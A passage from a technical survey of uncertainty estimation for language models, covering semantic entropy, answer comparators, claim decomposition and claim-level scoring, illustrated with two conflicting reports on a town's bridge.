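where s is the cosine between two answers' vectors. If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.8, and the anchor and the wrong answer have 0.7, the loss is 0.1. It drops to zero once the similarity to the wrong answer is 0.6 or less. Because all three answers respond to the same question, they share a topic and often much of their wording. The encoder can reduce the loss only by giving more weight to the words that carry the answer.

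To test the encoder, Hoche and colleagues measured how well disagreement among a model's answers predicts that its main answer is wrong. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the AUROC is 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four wrong–right pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

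The tests covered six models, three for text and three for images, each on three question sets. The encoder's training data came from none of these models or question sets. Hoche and colleagues upgraded seven published methods with the new encoder, and AUROC rose in 120 of 126 comparisons (7 methods × 18 pairings of model and question set). The best upgraded method averaged 0.76, against 0.68 for the best original. Filling in the table of scores for 20 answers took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for an NLI model. Three of the six losses came from a method that does not compare answers and uses the encoder only to weight the words of a single answer.

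Most of the gain depended on training with wrong answers to the same question. The best upgraded method had a mean AUROC of 0.76 with these answers, 0.71 when answers to other questions replaced them, and 0.68 with the untrained encoder. Training only on pairs of right answers reduced it to 0.65. Removing the question from the input reduced it only from 0.76 to 0.74.

*Anchor and Check* (2026) supports the view that borrowed comparators are a weak point. In its experiments on two sets of trivia questions, replacing exact matching of short answers with a small NLI model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026, even though the NLI model should have helped by recognising paraphrases.

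A higher AUROC does not prove that the new encoder is better at recognising when answers mean the same. Training pushed wrong answers away from right ones but never pulled wrong answers towards each other. If the encoder learned to scatter wrong answers, measured disagreement would be higher on questions the model got wrong, and AUROC would rise even if some of those answers meant the same. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder learns equivalence and not truth, citing two sentences that both call Madrid the capital of France and have a similarity of 0.98. One example is weak evidence, and checking the encoder against clusters sorted by a person, like those of McCabe and colleagues, would be a more direct test.

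The threshold for a match also has a large effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increased one clustering method's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75. Hoche and colleagues used 0.5 throughout to avoid tuning the threshold on the test results.

### How wording distorts the scores

The diagnostic tests by Hoche and colleagues show errors in both directions. A good comparator would give low scores to the contradictory pairs and high scores to the equivalent ones:

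| Pairs | Correct verdict | Existing comparator | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, one fact changed | Different | Sentence encoder: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same last four words, different fact | Different | Hidden states: 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Same | NLI model: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Same | NLI model: 0.27; sentence encoder: 0.36 | 0.57 |

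The sentence encoder gave contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91 and equivalent pairs 0.36. No threshold can correct this, because one low enough to match a typical full sentence with a bare name would also match a typical pair of contradictory answers. In the bridge reports, such an encoder could match the two conflicting cost estimates because they share wording, yet separate the lower one from the equivalent bare answer "$6.2 million" because they differ in length.

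These distortions also affect any uncertainty score computed from clusters. Raveendran and colleagues explain that merging answers with different meanings makes a model look more certain than it is, while splitting paraphrases into separate clusters makes it look less certain.

The new encoder puts the averages in the right order, but two of them are close to the threshold of 0.5, so many pairs with a changed fact probably score above it and many pairs of a sentence and a bare name probably score below it. None of these figures is an error rate. Hoche and colleagues built each set to expose a particular weakness, so an NLI model can score 0.29 on their pairs of unequal length and still be right more than 90% of the time on the ordinary answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled.

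### When correct answers differ

The triplet training relies on all correct answers to a question meaning the same thing. They do for "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" but not for "Name a continent". McCabe and colleagues built their set of 131 questions so that each has several correct answers, and the one asking for a piece of music by Beethoven has hundreds. If such questions were common in the training data, the encoder would learn to treat "Africa" and "Asia" as equivalent because both are right.

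Correctness is an even less reliable guide to whether two answers agree when the answers are long. Engineers might consider both replacing and repairing the bridge sound, so two reports could recommend different options and both be marked right, even though the council has to choose between them. Marking a whole report as right or wrong also discards most of the information in it. If a report contained 39 true claims and one false cost estimate, a strict grader would mark it wrong, and training would push it away from a fully correct report even though the two agreed on almost everything.

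Bidirectional entailment has the opposite problem of being too strict for long answers. Two reports entail each other only if every claim in each follows from the other. Suppose each report makes 40 claims, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of following from the other report. The chance that all 80 do is 0.95^80, or less than 2%. Almost every pair of reports would count as different, whether they differed on the bridge's opening date or its cost. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that it is hard to judge whether passages mean the same when they agree only in part, and their method splits such passages into separate claims before comparing answers.

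## Semantic entropy and its limits on long answers

Once a comparator has sorted a model's sampled answers into clusters, semantic entropy reduces the clusters to a single number, which is low when nearly all the answers share a meaning and high when they are spread over many. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024. It can work well on short factual answers, but on whole reports it mostly reflects their length.

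### From samples to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in the 2024 paper) and record the probability it gave to each answer.
2. Sort the answers into semantic clusters, usually by bidirectional entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster to get the probability of each meaning.
4. Take the entropy of these probabilities.

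If p(s | x) is the probability of answer s to question x, then cluster c has the probability p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers in c, and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the clusters.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The score is 0 if all the answers are in one cluster, and ln k if they are spread evenly over k clusters.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Combining the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

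Longer answers complicate the third step because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks exponentially with length. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token, although they note that this has little theoretical justification. They then divide each cluster's total by the sum over all clusters, because the adjusted probabilities no longer sum to 1. The 2023 paper estimates the entropy differently, by averaging −ln p(c | x) over the clusters and counting each cluster once. This would give 1.20 instead of 0.33 for the Paris example, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

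Farquhar and colleagues also propose a discrete version, which ignores the model's probabilities and uses the share of answers in each cluster. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models, and it performed about as well in their tests. The examples below use this version.

### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose the council asks the model behind Report A ten times what the town should do about the bridge in 2027. Six answers recommend replacing it, three recommend repairing the girders and one recommends closing it. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. Other comparators could cluster the same ten answers differently:

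| What the comparator does | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the three recommendations | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Also splits the replacement answers, because some add a cost or a month | 3, 2, 1, 3, 1 | 1.50 |
| Merges replacement with repair, because both mean building work in 2027 | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

The model is equally uncertain in all three rows. Only the comparator has changed, yet the highest score is more than four times the lowest.

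Each of these clusterings is defensible. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how models answer medical questions, describes the clustering of open-ended answers as "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. It argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping. That is fair if the comparator applies the same level of detail to every question, since the scores can then still rank the questions. But if it splits answers more finely on some questions than on others, the ranking partly reflects the comparator's inconsistency.

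The judge that compares answers can also be better at recognising some meanings than others, for instance because one recommendation tends to come in short answers and another in long ones. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, prove that this makes the entropy harder to estimate, even if the sizes of the differences are known exactly, because the right correction for a verdict depends on what the answers mean, which is unknown. They study a weak judge that is only slightly more likely to match two answers with the same meaning than two with different meanings, and this small difference in probability is its edge. With three meanings and an equal edge on each, estimates can still become accurate as the number of answers n grows if the edge shrinks more slowly than n^(−3/4). If the edge varies between meanings, the limit is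 almost always n^(−5/8). For 10,000 answers, these limits are roughly 0.001 and 0.003. The proof concerns very large samples, so it doesn't show how much this matters for ten answers and a good judge.

### Graded similarity

Semantic entropy treats all clusters as equally different. "Replace the bridge in 2027" counts as no closer to "replace it in 2028" than to "close it for good". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with graded similarities. Their method puts the similarities between N answers into an N-by-N table, scaled so that each answer's similarity to itself is 1/N. It then computes the table's eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1 and play the role of the cluster probabilities:

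KLE(x) = −Σ λ ln λ.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 0.69 if the answers have nothing in common, 0.33 if s is 0.8, and 0 if they are equivalent. If the similarity is 1 within each cluster and 0 between clusters, the eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the answers, and the score equals ordinary semantic entropy. For the ten bridge answers, the score is again 0.90.

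### How well the score predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with answers averaging 96 characters. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old.

Tests by Hoche and colleagues in 2026 show how much the result depends on the comparator. Across their 18 pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy with an off-the-shelf NLI model had a mean AUROC of 0.61. On one question set, WebQuestions, it was 0.49, no better than guessing. Replacing the NLI model with their trained encoder, with no other change to the method, raised the mean to 0.73. The encoder also raised the mean for kernel language entropy from 0.68 to 0.76. The 0.61 is not directly comparable with the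 higher figure that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024, because their main tests used GPT-3.5 as the comparator and covered different models and mostly different questions.

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly low AUROC of 0.60 for one model on seven question sets. This is weaker evidence because the study counted an answer as right if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer was above 0.85. General sentence encoders can score contradictory answers that high (see the previous section), so many of the correctness labels may be wrong.

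The best recent result for semantic entropy comes from problems whose answer is a single number. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used it to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. On 250 school maths problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, a measure of difficulty.

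On a second set, of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs, while a simple rule that counted the digits and operations in each question had 0.84 and 0.83. Models make more mistakes and vary more on hard questions, so a high AUROC may just mean that the score has identified the hard questions. A council could recognize that a question about an old bridge is hard without sampling ten reports.

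Sampling also takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states during one answer whether the semantic entropy would be high. The classifier needs no extra samples, but it was less accurate than sampling and requires access to the model's internals. In the maths tests by Pishehvar and colleagues, five samples worked as well as ten, while three were clearly worse. With ten samples, the procedure cost about 39% more than sending every question to the larger model.

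The 2026 tests all measured the uncertainty of models with at most about eight billion parameters, and none used whole reports. They therefore give little direct evidence about the strongest current models or long answers.

### Consistent errors

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples mean the same thing, whether or not they are true. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it does not help with systematic errors, such as common misconceptions learned from training data.

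In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these systematic errors separately. They compared a model's main answer with 15 further samples and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors whose samples formed a single cluster. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because right answers vary more often than these errors do.

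They also found that, on a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The share of errors that semantic entropy cannot detect therefore rose with model size. If the trend has continued, semantic entropy will miss a larger share of the errors that today's best models make.

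Small models can be consistently wrong too. Mudgal (2026) found in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that Gemma3-1B had near-zero semantic entropy on all five of his question sets, although many of its answers were wrong. Bera and colleagues saw similar behaviour on unanswerable questions, where their model kept inventing answers instead of declining and showed no more uncertainty than usual.

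Sometimes a model's internals show signs of uncertainty even when its sampled answers agree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, while its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

A second model can expose some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama wasn't necessarily right on the rest, but for the council, one report from each of two models may be more useful than ten from the same model.

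### Where the answers differ

A high score shows that answers differ, but not where. If ten full reports split 6, 3 and 1 over the year the bridge opened and agreed on everything else, the score would be 0.90, the same as for the split over what to do with the bridge. An engineer with only the score would still have to read the reports to find the difference and decide whether it mattered.

With only two reports, the discrete score is 0 if the comparator puts them in the same cluster and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it puts them in different clusters.

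### Why long answers fragment

Bidirectional entailment is too strict for long reports, as the previous section explained, so whole-answer clustering gets worse as answers get longer, even if the model is no less certain of each claim. If two sampled answers match on each of n independent claims with probability 0.95, they match on all of them with probability 0.95^n. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which gives the following:

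| Claims per answer | Chance that two answers match on every claim | Expected matches among 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 35 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 16 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.3 |

At 40 claims, the six matches might all come from one cluster of four reports, which contains six pairs. The other six reports would each form their own cluster, and the semantic entropy would be 1.75. This is almost twice the 0.90 for the ten short answers split between replacing, repairing and closing the bridge, even though any two of the long reports agree on about 95% of their claims. At 100 claims, nearly every report is its own cluster, and the score is close to ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Almost any question that calls for a long report would score near this maximum, so the score could no longer identify the questions on which the model is unsure.

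The claims in a real report are not independent. A model that finds less rust will probably also recommend cheaper repairs and a later replacement. If the 40 claims came in eight groups of five that always changed together, two reports would match with probability 0.95^8, or 0.66, and there would be much less fragmentation.

Omissions have the opposite effect. When Farquhar and colleagues had a model regenerate sentences in a biography, one version might cover the person's family and the next their profession. A report that leaves out the bat licence does not entail one that mentions it, even if the two agree on everything they both cover. For reports whose contents vary this much, a 95% chance of a match on each claim is probably too high.

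Even a little extra detail can split answers that agree into separate clusters. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, nearly all the samples correctly named Canberra, but several added invented details about its region or history. These details kept the samples from entailing one another, so they fell into separate clusters and the entropy reached its maximum. They solved the problem by extracting a short final answer from each sample and clustering only those answers.

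### What a looser comparator misses

Extracting a short answer doesn't work for the bridge reports, because comparing only the recommendations would hide the conflict over cost.

A comparator could instead tolerate a few differences, for example by matching two 40-claim reports that agree on at least 36 claims. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of a match rises from 13% to 95%, which largely removes the fragmentation. But this rule counts differences without weighing their importance, so two reports that differed only in the cost and the recommendation would agree on 38 claims and end up in the same cluster.

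Another option is to match any two answers that do not contradict each other. For short answers about single claims, Farquhar and colleagues used a cautious version of this rule that also required at least one answer to entail the other. Two long reports would usually fail that extra condition, because each contains something the other lacks. Without it, a report that lists a bat licence as a requirement would match one that never mentions bats. Vague reports would also match too easily. A report that dates a bridge to the 1930s is compatible with one that dates it to 1934 and another that dates it to 1937, so a program could put all three in one cluster even though the last two conflict.

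Graded similarity avoids the all-or-nothing choice, but it can rank disagreements in the wrong order. For example, the similarity of two reports could be the share of claims on which they agree. If ten reports differ from one another on a scattered 5% of their claims, all of them trivial, every pair has a similarity of 0.95 and the kernel language entropy is 0.28. If instead five reports put the cost at $6.2 million, five put it at $9.4 million, and all ten agree on the other 39 claims, the similarity is 1 within each group and 0.975 between the groups, and the entropy is only 0.07. The disagreement about cost could change the council's decision, yet it gets a lower score than the trivial differences.

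*AGSC* (2026) splits all the sampled answers into sentences and groups them by theme, letting a sentence belong partly to several groups. The grouping becomes unstable where the boundary between themes is unclear. It also doesn't take into account whether sentences agree, so the two cost estimates would probably end up in the same group, and another method would still have to detect the conflict.

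## Splitting answers into claims and scoring each one

Bidirectional entailment classifies two reports as different whether they disagree on one claim or on forty. A common remedy is to have a language model split a report into claims and a comparator score each claim against other answers to the same question. Readers can then see which claims the other answers support. The scores depend on the quality of the split, because the comparator can't check anything the split left out.

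### Where to stop splitting

Most methods aim for atomic claims, which have no parts that could be true or false separately. "The bridge opened in 1934 and has lost a third of its steel" is not atomic, because a second report could confirm the date but deny the steel loss. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when such sentences were left whole, the checking model often accepted them on evidence for only one part.

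Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but the California claim also contains "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". A prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to split a conjunction only if its parts could get different verdicts, which is a practical stopping rule. It also instructs the model to keep dates, quantities and negations but drop hedges. Dropping hedges can hide a disagreement about confidence between reports.

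*The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that forcing claims into a fixed template of six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) broke short claims into fragments too vague to check. Letting the number of claims vary avoided this.

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter unit from linguistics. Its method, QASemConsistency, splits text into question–answer pairs that each link one verb or event noun to one participant or circumstance. In the paper's example, a news summary mentions "a man who died of measles", but the article reports only that the man had measles and that the cause of death was unknown. Marking the whole claim "The man died of measles" as wrong doesn't show where the error is. With pairs, the article supports "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? From measles".

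The researchers collected 3,098 such pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers, and had three people check each one against a source text. Their agreement was between 0.67 and 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some pairs and not others, so coarser claims would often have mixed supported and unsupported information. GPT-4o was the best automatic checker, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 82%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported pairs and the accuracy on unsupported pairs, and guessing gives 50%.

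This precision helps locate exactly where A3 and B3, the two cost estimates, conflict. But the pair "How much would something cost? $6.2 million" leaves out the site, the demolition and the price year. The human checkers could see the full text, whereas a comparator given only the pairs could mistake the prices of two different things for a conflict. The method also has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so it does not distinguish a contradiction from an omission.

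### Putting the context back

A claim taken out of a report loses the sentences around it, so the program has to replace pronouns with names and add any conditions that the surrounding text supplied. Suppose Report A has this paragraph under the heading "Cars and light vans":

> The bridge is safe to use. It opened in the 1930s, and work on it cannot start without a licence to disturb the bats under its deck. The town should replace it in 2027.

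A program could split it well or badly:

| Good claim | Bad claim | Effect of the bad claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street bridge is safe for cars and light vans to use. | The bridge is safe to use. | It falsely conflicts with Report B's warning about heavy lorries. |
| The Mill Street bridge opened in the 1930s. | It opened in the 1930s. | It could falsely conflict with a sentence about when the mill opened. |
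| Work on the Mill Street bridge cannot start without a licence to disturb the bats under its deck. | Work on the bridge cannot start. | It falsely conflicts with Report B's plan to repair the girders in 2027. |
| The town should replace the Mill Street bridge in 2027. | (None) | The detector misses the conflict between the recommendations. |

The program has to work out which sentences the heading applies to. Copying the heading into every claim would create false ones, such as that the bridge opened in the 1930s only for cars and light vans.

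Claims extracted from text full of advice often lose their conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical answer stating that if certain tests are rare, the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist. A model with a prompt designed for biographies extracted "The tests are rare", which the answer only supposes, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition. The researchers checked three answers by hand and found that 17 of the 75 claims from this prompt were incomplete in this way, compared with 4 of 39 from a prompt written for medical answers. Three answers are too few for a reliable rate, but the problem may also affect a bridge report, which has more in common with medical advice than with a biography.

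A claim can seem complete and still lack context that matters. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. A fact-checker given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim. In their test, a model writes the fullest possible version of a claim, and a program searches for evidence on both versions. The missing context matters if the verdict changes. The same test would work for comparing two reports, where context is missing if adding it changes the comparator's label. For example, adding "for cars and light vans" to A4 changes the label from contradiction to neutral.

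The model that splits the text can also introduce errors. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes models that replace a statement in the passage with information from their training, so that the extracted claim contradicts the passage. If a report gave the wrong opening year for a bridge, the model might extract a claim with the right year. A detector would then miss a real conflict with a second report that gave the right year, or flag a false conflict with one that made the same mistake.

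### How well extraction works

Metropolitansky and Larson built a program called Claimify, which goes through an answer sentence by sentence and uses a language model for three steps:

1. Remove everything that is not a verifiable fact.
2. Resolve ambiguous wording with the help of the question and nearby sentences, or discard the sentence if readers would probably not agree on its meaning.
3. Split the rest into claims that make sense alone, and put any inferred words in brackets.

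The test of Claimify used 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. According to a model judge, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, compared with 89.1% to 99.2% for three other methods. VeriScore scored 99.2% partly by extracting less. Its claims covered 56% of the verifiable information in the answers, compared with 88% for Claimify. Claimify discarded at most 5.4% of sentences because it could not resolve their ambiguity.

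Missing context was a common problem for every method. For about one in five of Claimify's claims, adding the missing context changed the verdict or showed that the evidence concerned something else, and the other methods did only slightly worse. But adding context to a claim also gives the model more chances to add something wrong. In the tests for *TriQua* (2026), VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained but followed from the source less often than some other methods' claims did.

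Two of Claimify's design choices would cause problems with the bridge reports. Its first step removes recommendations because they are not verifiable facts, so it would discard both claims in row 6. Its second step can take headings into account, but the tests did not use this option. Without it, "The bridge is safe to use" would probably remain misleadingly broad.

### Four ways to score a claim

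Once a program has the claims, it can score each one by how well other answers support it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, sort the existing methods into four families. All of them start with one answer to check and m further samples from the same model. All but the graph methods use a consistency measure η(x, c), which is high when text x agrees with claim c. Given an NLI model's probabilities of entailment (p_e) and contradiction (p_c), the measure can be

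- entailment, p_e;
- non-contradiction, 1 − p_c; or
- contrasted entailment, p_e / (p_e + p_c), which ignores the neutral label.

**Claim against whole response.** The program compares the claim with the full text of each sample r and averages the results:

score(c) = (1/m) Σ η(r, c), summed over the samples.

LUQ (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence using contrasted entailment, and its variant LUQ-Atomic scores each claim.

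**Claim against best-matching claim.** The program also splits every sample, and counts only the claim d in each sample that gives the highest value:

score(c) = (1/m) Σ max η(d, c), with the maximum over the claims d in each sample.

LUQ-Pair does this with sentences because an NLI model may struggle with a long text. The next section covers the separate problem of matching a claim to its counterpart when there are only two reports.

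**Claim turned into a question.** A language model writes a question that the claim would answer. The original model then answers the question several times, and the program compares one answer, a₀, with the m others:

score(c) = (1/m) Σ η(a₀, a), summed over the other answers a.

The long-form version of semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues also takes this approach, but it clusters the answers and computes their entropy instead of averaging similarity scores. Asking questions is useful for comparing reports because a model will answer a question about bats even if it left them out of its report.

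**Centrality in a graph.** Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, draw a network with a node for every sample and every distinct claim, and link a sample to each claim it entails. Counting a claim's links gives the number of samples that support it, so this count is equivalent to the claim-against-response score with entailment. Other measures also take account of which samples those are. Closeness centrality, for example, depends on the number of links on the shortest path from the claim to every other node v. With m samples and k claims,

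closeness(c) = (m + 2(k − 1)) / Σ dist(c, v).

Suppose three samples all mention rust, and the first two also date the bridge to 1934. Only the first mentions bats, and only the third mentions flooding. The bat and flooding claims each have one link, but their closeness differs. The distances from the bat claim to the other six nodes add up to 15, which gives a closeness of 9/15 = 0.60. For the flooding claim, they add up to 17, which gives 9/17 = 0.53. The bat claim scores higher because the sample that contains it has more in common with the others. This helps if typical samples are more reliable, but it also lowers the score of a correct claim in an unusual sample.

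### Scoring the cost estimate

Suppose the council asks the model behind Report A for four more reports and wants to score A3, the estimate of $6.2 million. A comparator might give these probabilities (invented for the example):

| Cost in the other report | Entailment by the whole report | Entailment by the best single claim | Contradiction by the whole report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.2 million | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
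| $5.5 million for construction and $0.7 million for demolition | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| $9.4 million | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.44** | **0.30** | **0.26** |

With entailment as the measure, A3 scores 0.44 against whole responses and 0.30 against the best-matching claims. The difference comes mostly from the second report, which supports the total only if the comparator adds two claims together. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) handles such cases by letting a model judge choose several claims that together entail another. It also recommends splitting both texts to the same level of detail, but this would help here only if the program kept the total as a single claim in one report and combined the two claims into a total in the other.

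### Which scores predict errors

Bouchard and colleagues compared the families on two sets of questions, one for 500 biographies and the other for facts about a total of 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each question, five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick) each wrote one answer to check and ten samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into about 25 claims each and marked every claim right or wrong against Wikipedia.

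Splitting the answers into claims introduced few errors. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found that one misstated the source and 13 needed more context, while only three claims were missing. But these were encyclopaedic answers, which have fewer conditions and recommendations than a report for a council.

The table gives each family's AUROC for telling right claims or sentences from wrong ones, averaged over the five models. For each model and question set, it uses the family's best-performing measure:

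| Family | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole response | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim in a graph | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim turned into a question | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sentence against whole response | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sentence against best-matching sentence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentence turned into a question | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The simplest claim-level method, which uses entailment to compare each claim with each whole response, did about as well as the graph methods. It had the highest AUROC in three of the ten pairings of model and question set, and was within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. It also took much less computation. With ten samples and 25 claims, it requires 250 comparisons, while the graph methods require about 750, plus about 20 extra calls to a language model to split the samples and merge their claims. Five samples worked almost as well as ten.

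Jiang and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for closeness centrality. On GPT-4 biographies with ten samples, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for counting supporting samples, and it was also better at picking out false claims. They used a language model to judge entailment, while Bouchard and colleagues used a small NLI model, so the benefit of a graph may depend on how entailment is judged as well as on the models and questions.

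Turning claims into questions failed largely because many questions have several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model can correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, which looks like uncertainty. A5 would have the same problem, because the model could answer "What does the town need before work can start?" with money, a contractor or a road closure instead of bats. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger units that each contain several atomic claims.

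Bouchard and colleagues tested best matches only between sentences, because matching claims would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per question. Matching claims is the test that would matter most for comparing two reports. The result for sentences may not hold for claims, since a sentence often mixes several claims and its best match may agree with only some of them.

### Silence and contradiction

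All these scores were built to predict factual errors from repeated samples of one model. A low score means that the other samples do not support a claim, either because they contradict it or because they leave it out. In the cost example, the report that gives $9.4 million and the report that gives no cost have almost the same entailment scores, 0.02 and 0.03, but very different non-contradiction scores, 0.05 and 0.98.

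Entailment was nevertheless the better predictor of errors. When claims were compared with whole responses, entailment had a mean AUROC of 0.77 on biographies and 0.69 on science and geography, while non-contradiction had 0.69 and 0.64. This is probably because other samples often omit a detail the model invented in one, but few explicitly contradict it. Zhang and colleagues chose entailment for LUQ for a similar reason. They argued that two responses can be largely unrelated without contradicting each other, and that this is itself a sign of uncertainty. But when Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores to rate whole answers on science and geography, measures based on non-contradiction did best among the claim-level methods.

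Predicting errors and finding conflicts are different tasks, so this evidence does not favour entailment for comparing the council's two reports. Models differ in what they include, and omissions far outnumber conflicts in the paired texts that Hossain and Karmaker collected. If a program scored Report A's claims against Report B by entailment alone, the bat licence would score about as low as the disputed cost. If it used non-contradiction alone, the disputed cost would score low, but the bat licence would score as high as the claim about rust, on which both reports agree.

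Contrasted entailment does not solve this. For the report that omits the cost, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6, which looks like moderate support. Swapping the two probabilities would give 0.4, even though the report would still contain nothing about cost.

Non-contradiction also works poorly for finding the best match, because the formula takes the highest value in each sample and almost any unrelated claim has a high value. In the report that gives $9.4 million, a sentence about rust does not contradict A3, so the report would score near 1 despite the conflict. This probably explains why matching sentences by non-contradiction did no better than guessing on science and geography, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.50.

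A detector for two reports can avoid these problems by keeping the entailment and contradiction probabilities separate. High entailment indicates agreement, high contradiction indicates conflict, and low values for both indicate an omission. *EvoTrustRAG* uses three such labels to check claims against source documents, but its headline error rate combines contradicted claims with claims that lack enough evidence.

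The distinction also affects what a program should do with a low score. Bouchard and colleagues found that deleting the least-supported half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. If the council did the same with Report A, it could delete the bat licence because few other samples mentioned it, and the cost estimate because they disagreed about it. Bouchard and colleagues warn that such editing makes the remaining text seem more certain than it should, so their software keeps the original answer and every claim's score.

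## Finding which claims conflict across two texts

A program that compares two reports first has to pair claims from each that are about the same matter, because a comparator can only label the pairs it receives. Many conflicts get lost at this stage. Models are good at recognising a conflict when given the two sentences, but much worse at finding those sentences in two full texts.

### Pairing the bridge claims by hand

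Hossain and Karmaker had language models label overlaps and conflicts in pairs of texts. Their instructions included the useful rule that two sentences belong together only if they answer the same specific question. A shared topic is not enough, since nearly every sentence in the bridge reports is about the bridge.

B6 contains two recommendations, so it helps to split it into B6a (repair the girders in 2027) and B6b (put off replacement for ten years). The rule then gives these pairs:

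| Question | Pair | Tempting wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| How much steel have the girders lost? | A1 and B1 | A1 and B6a, which both mention the girders |
| When did the bridge open? | A2 and B2 | None |
| What would a new bridge cost? | A3 and B3 | A3 and B6b, which both concern a new bridge |
| Which vehicles can use the bridge safely? | A4 and B4 | None |
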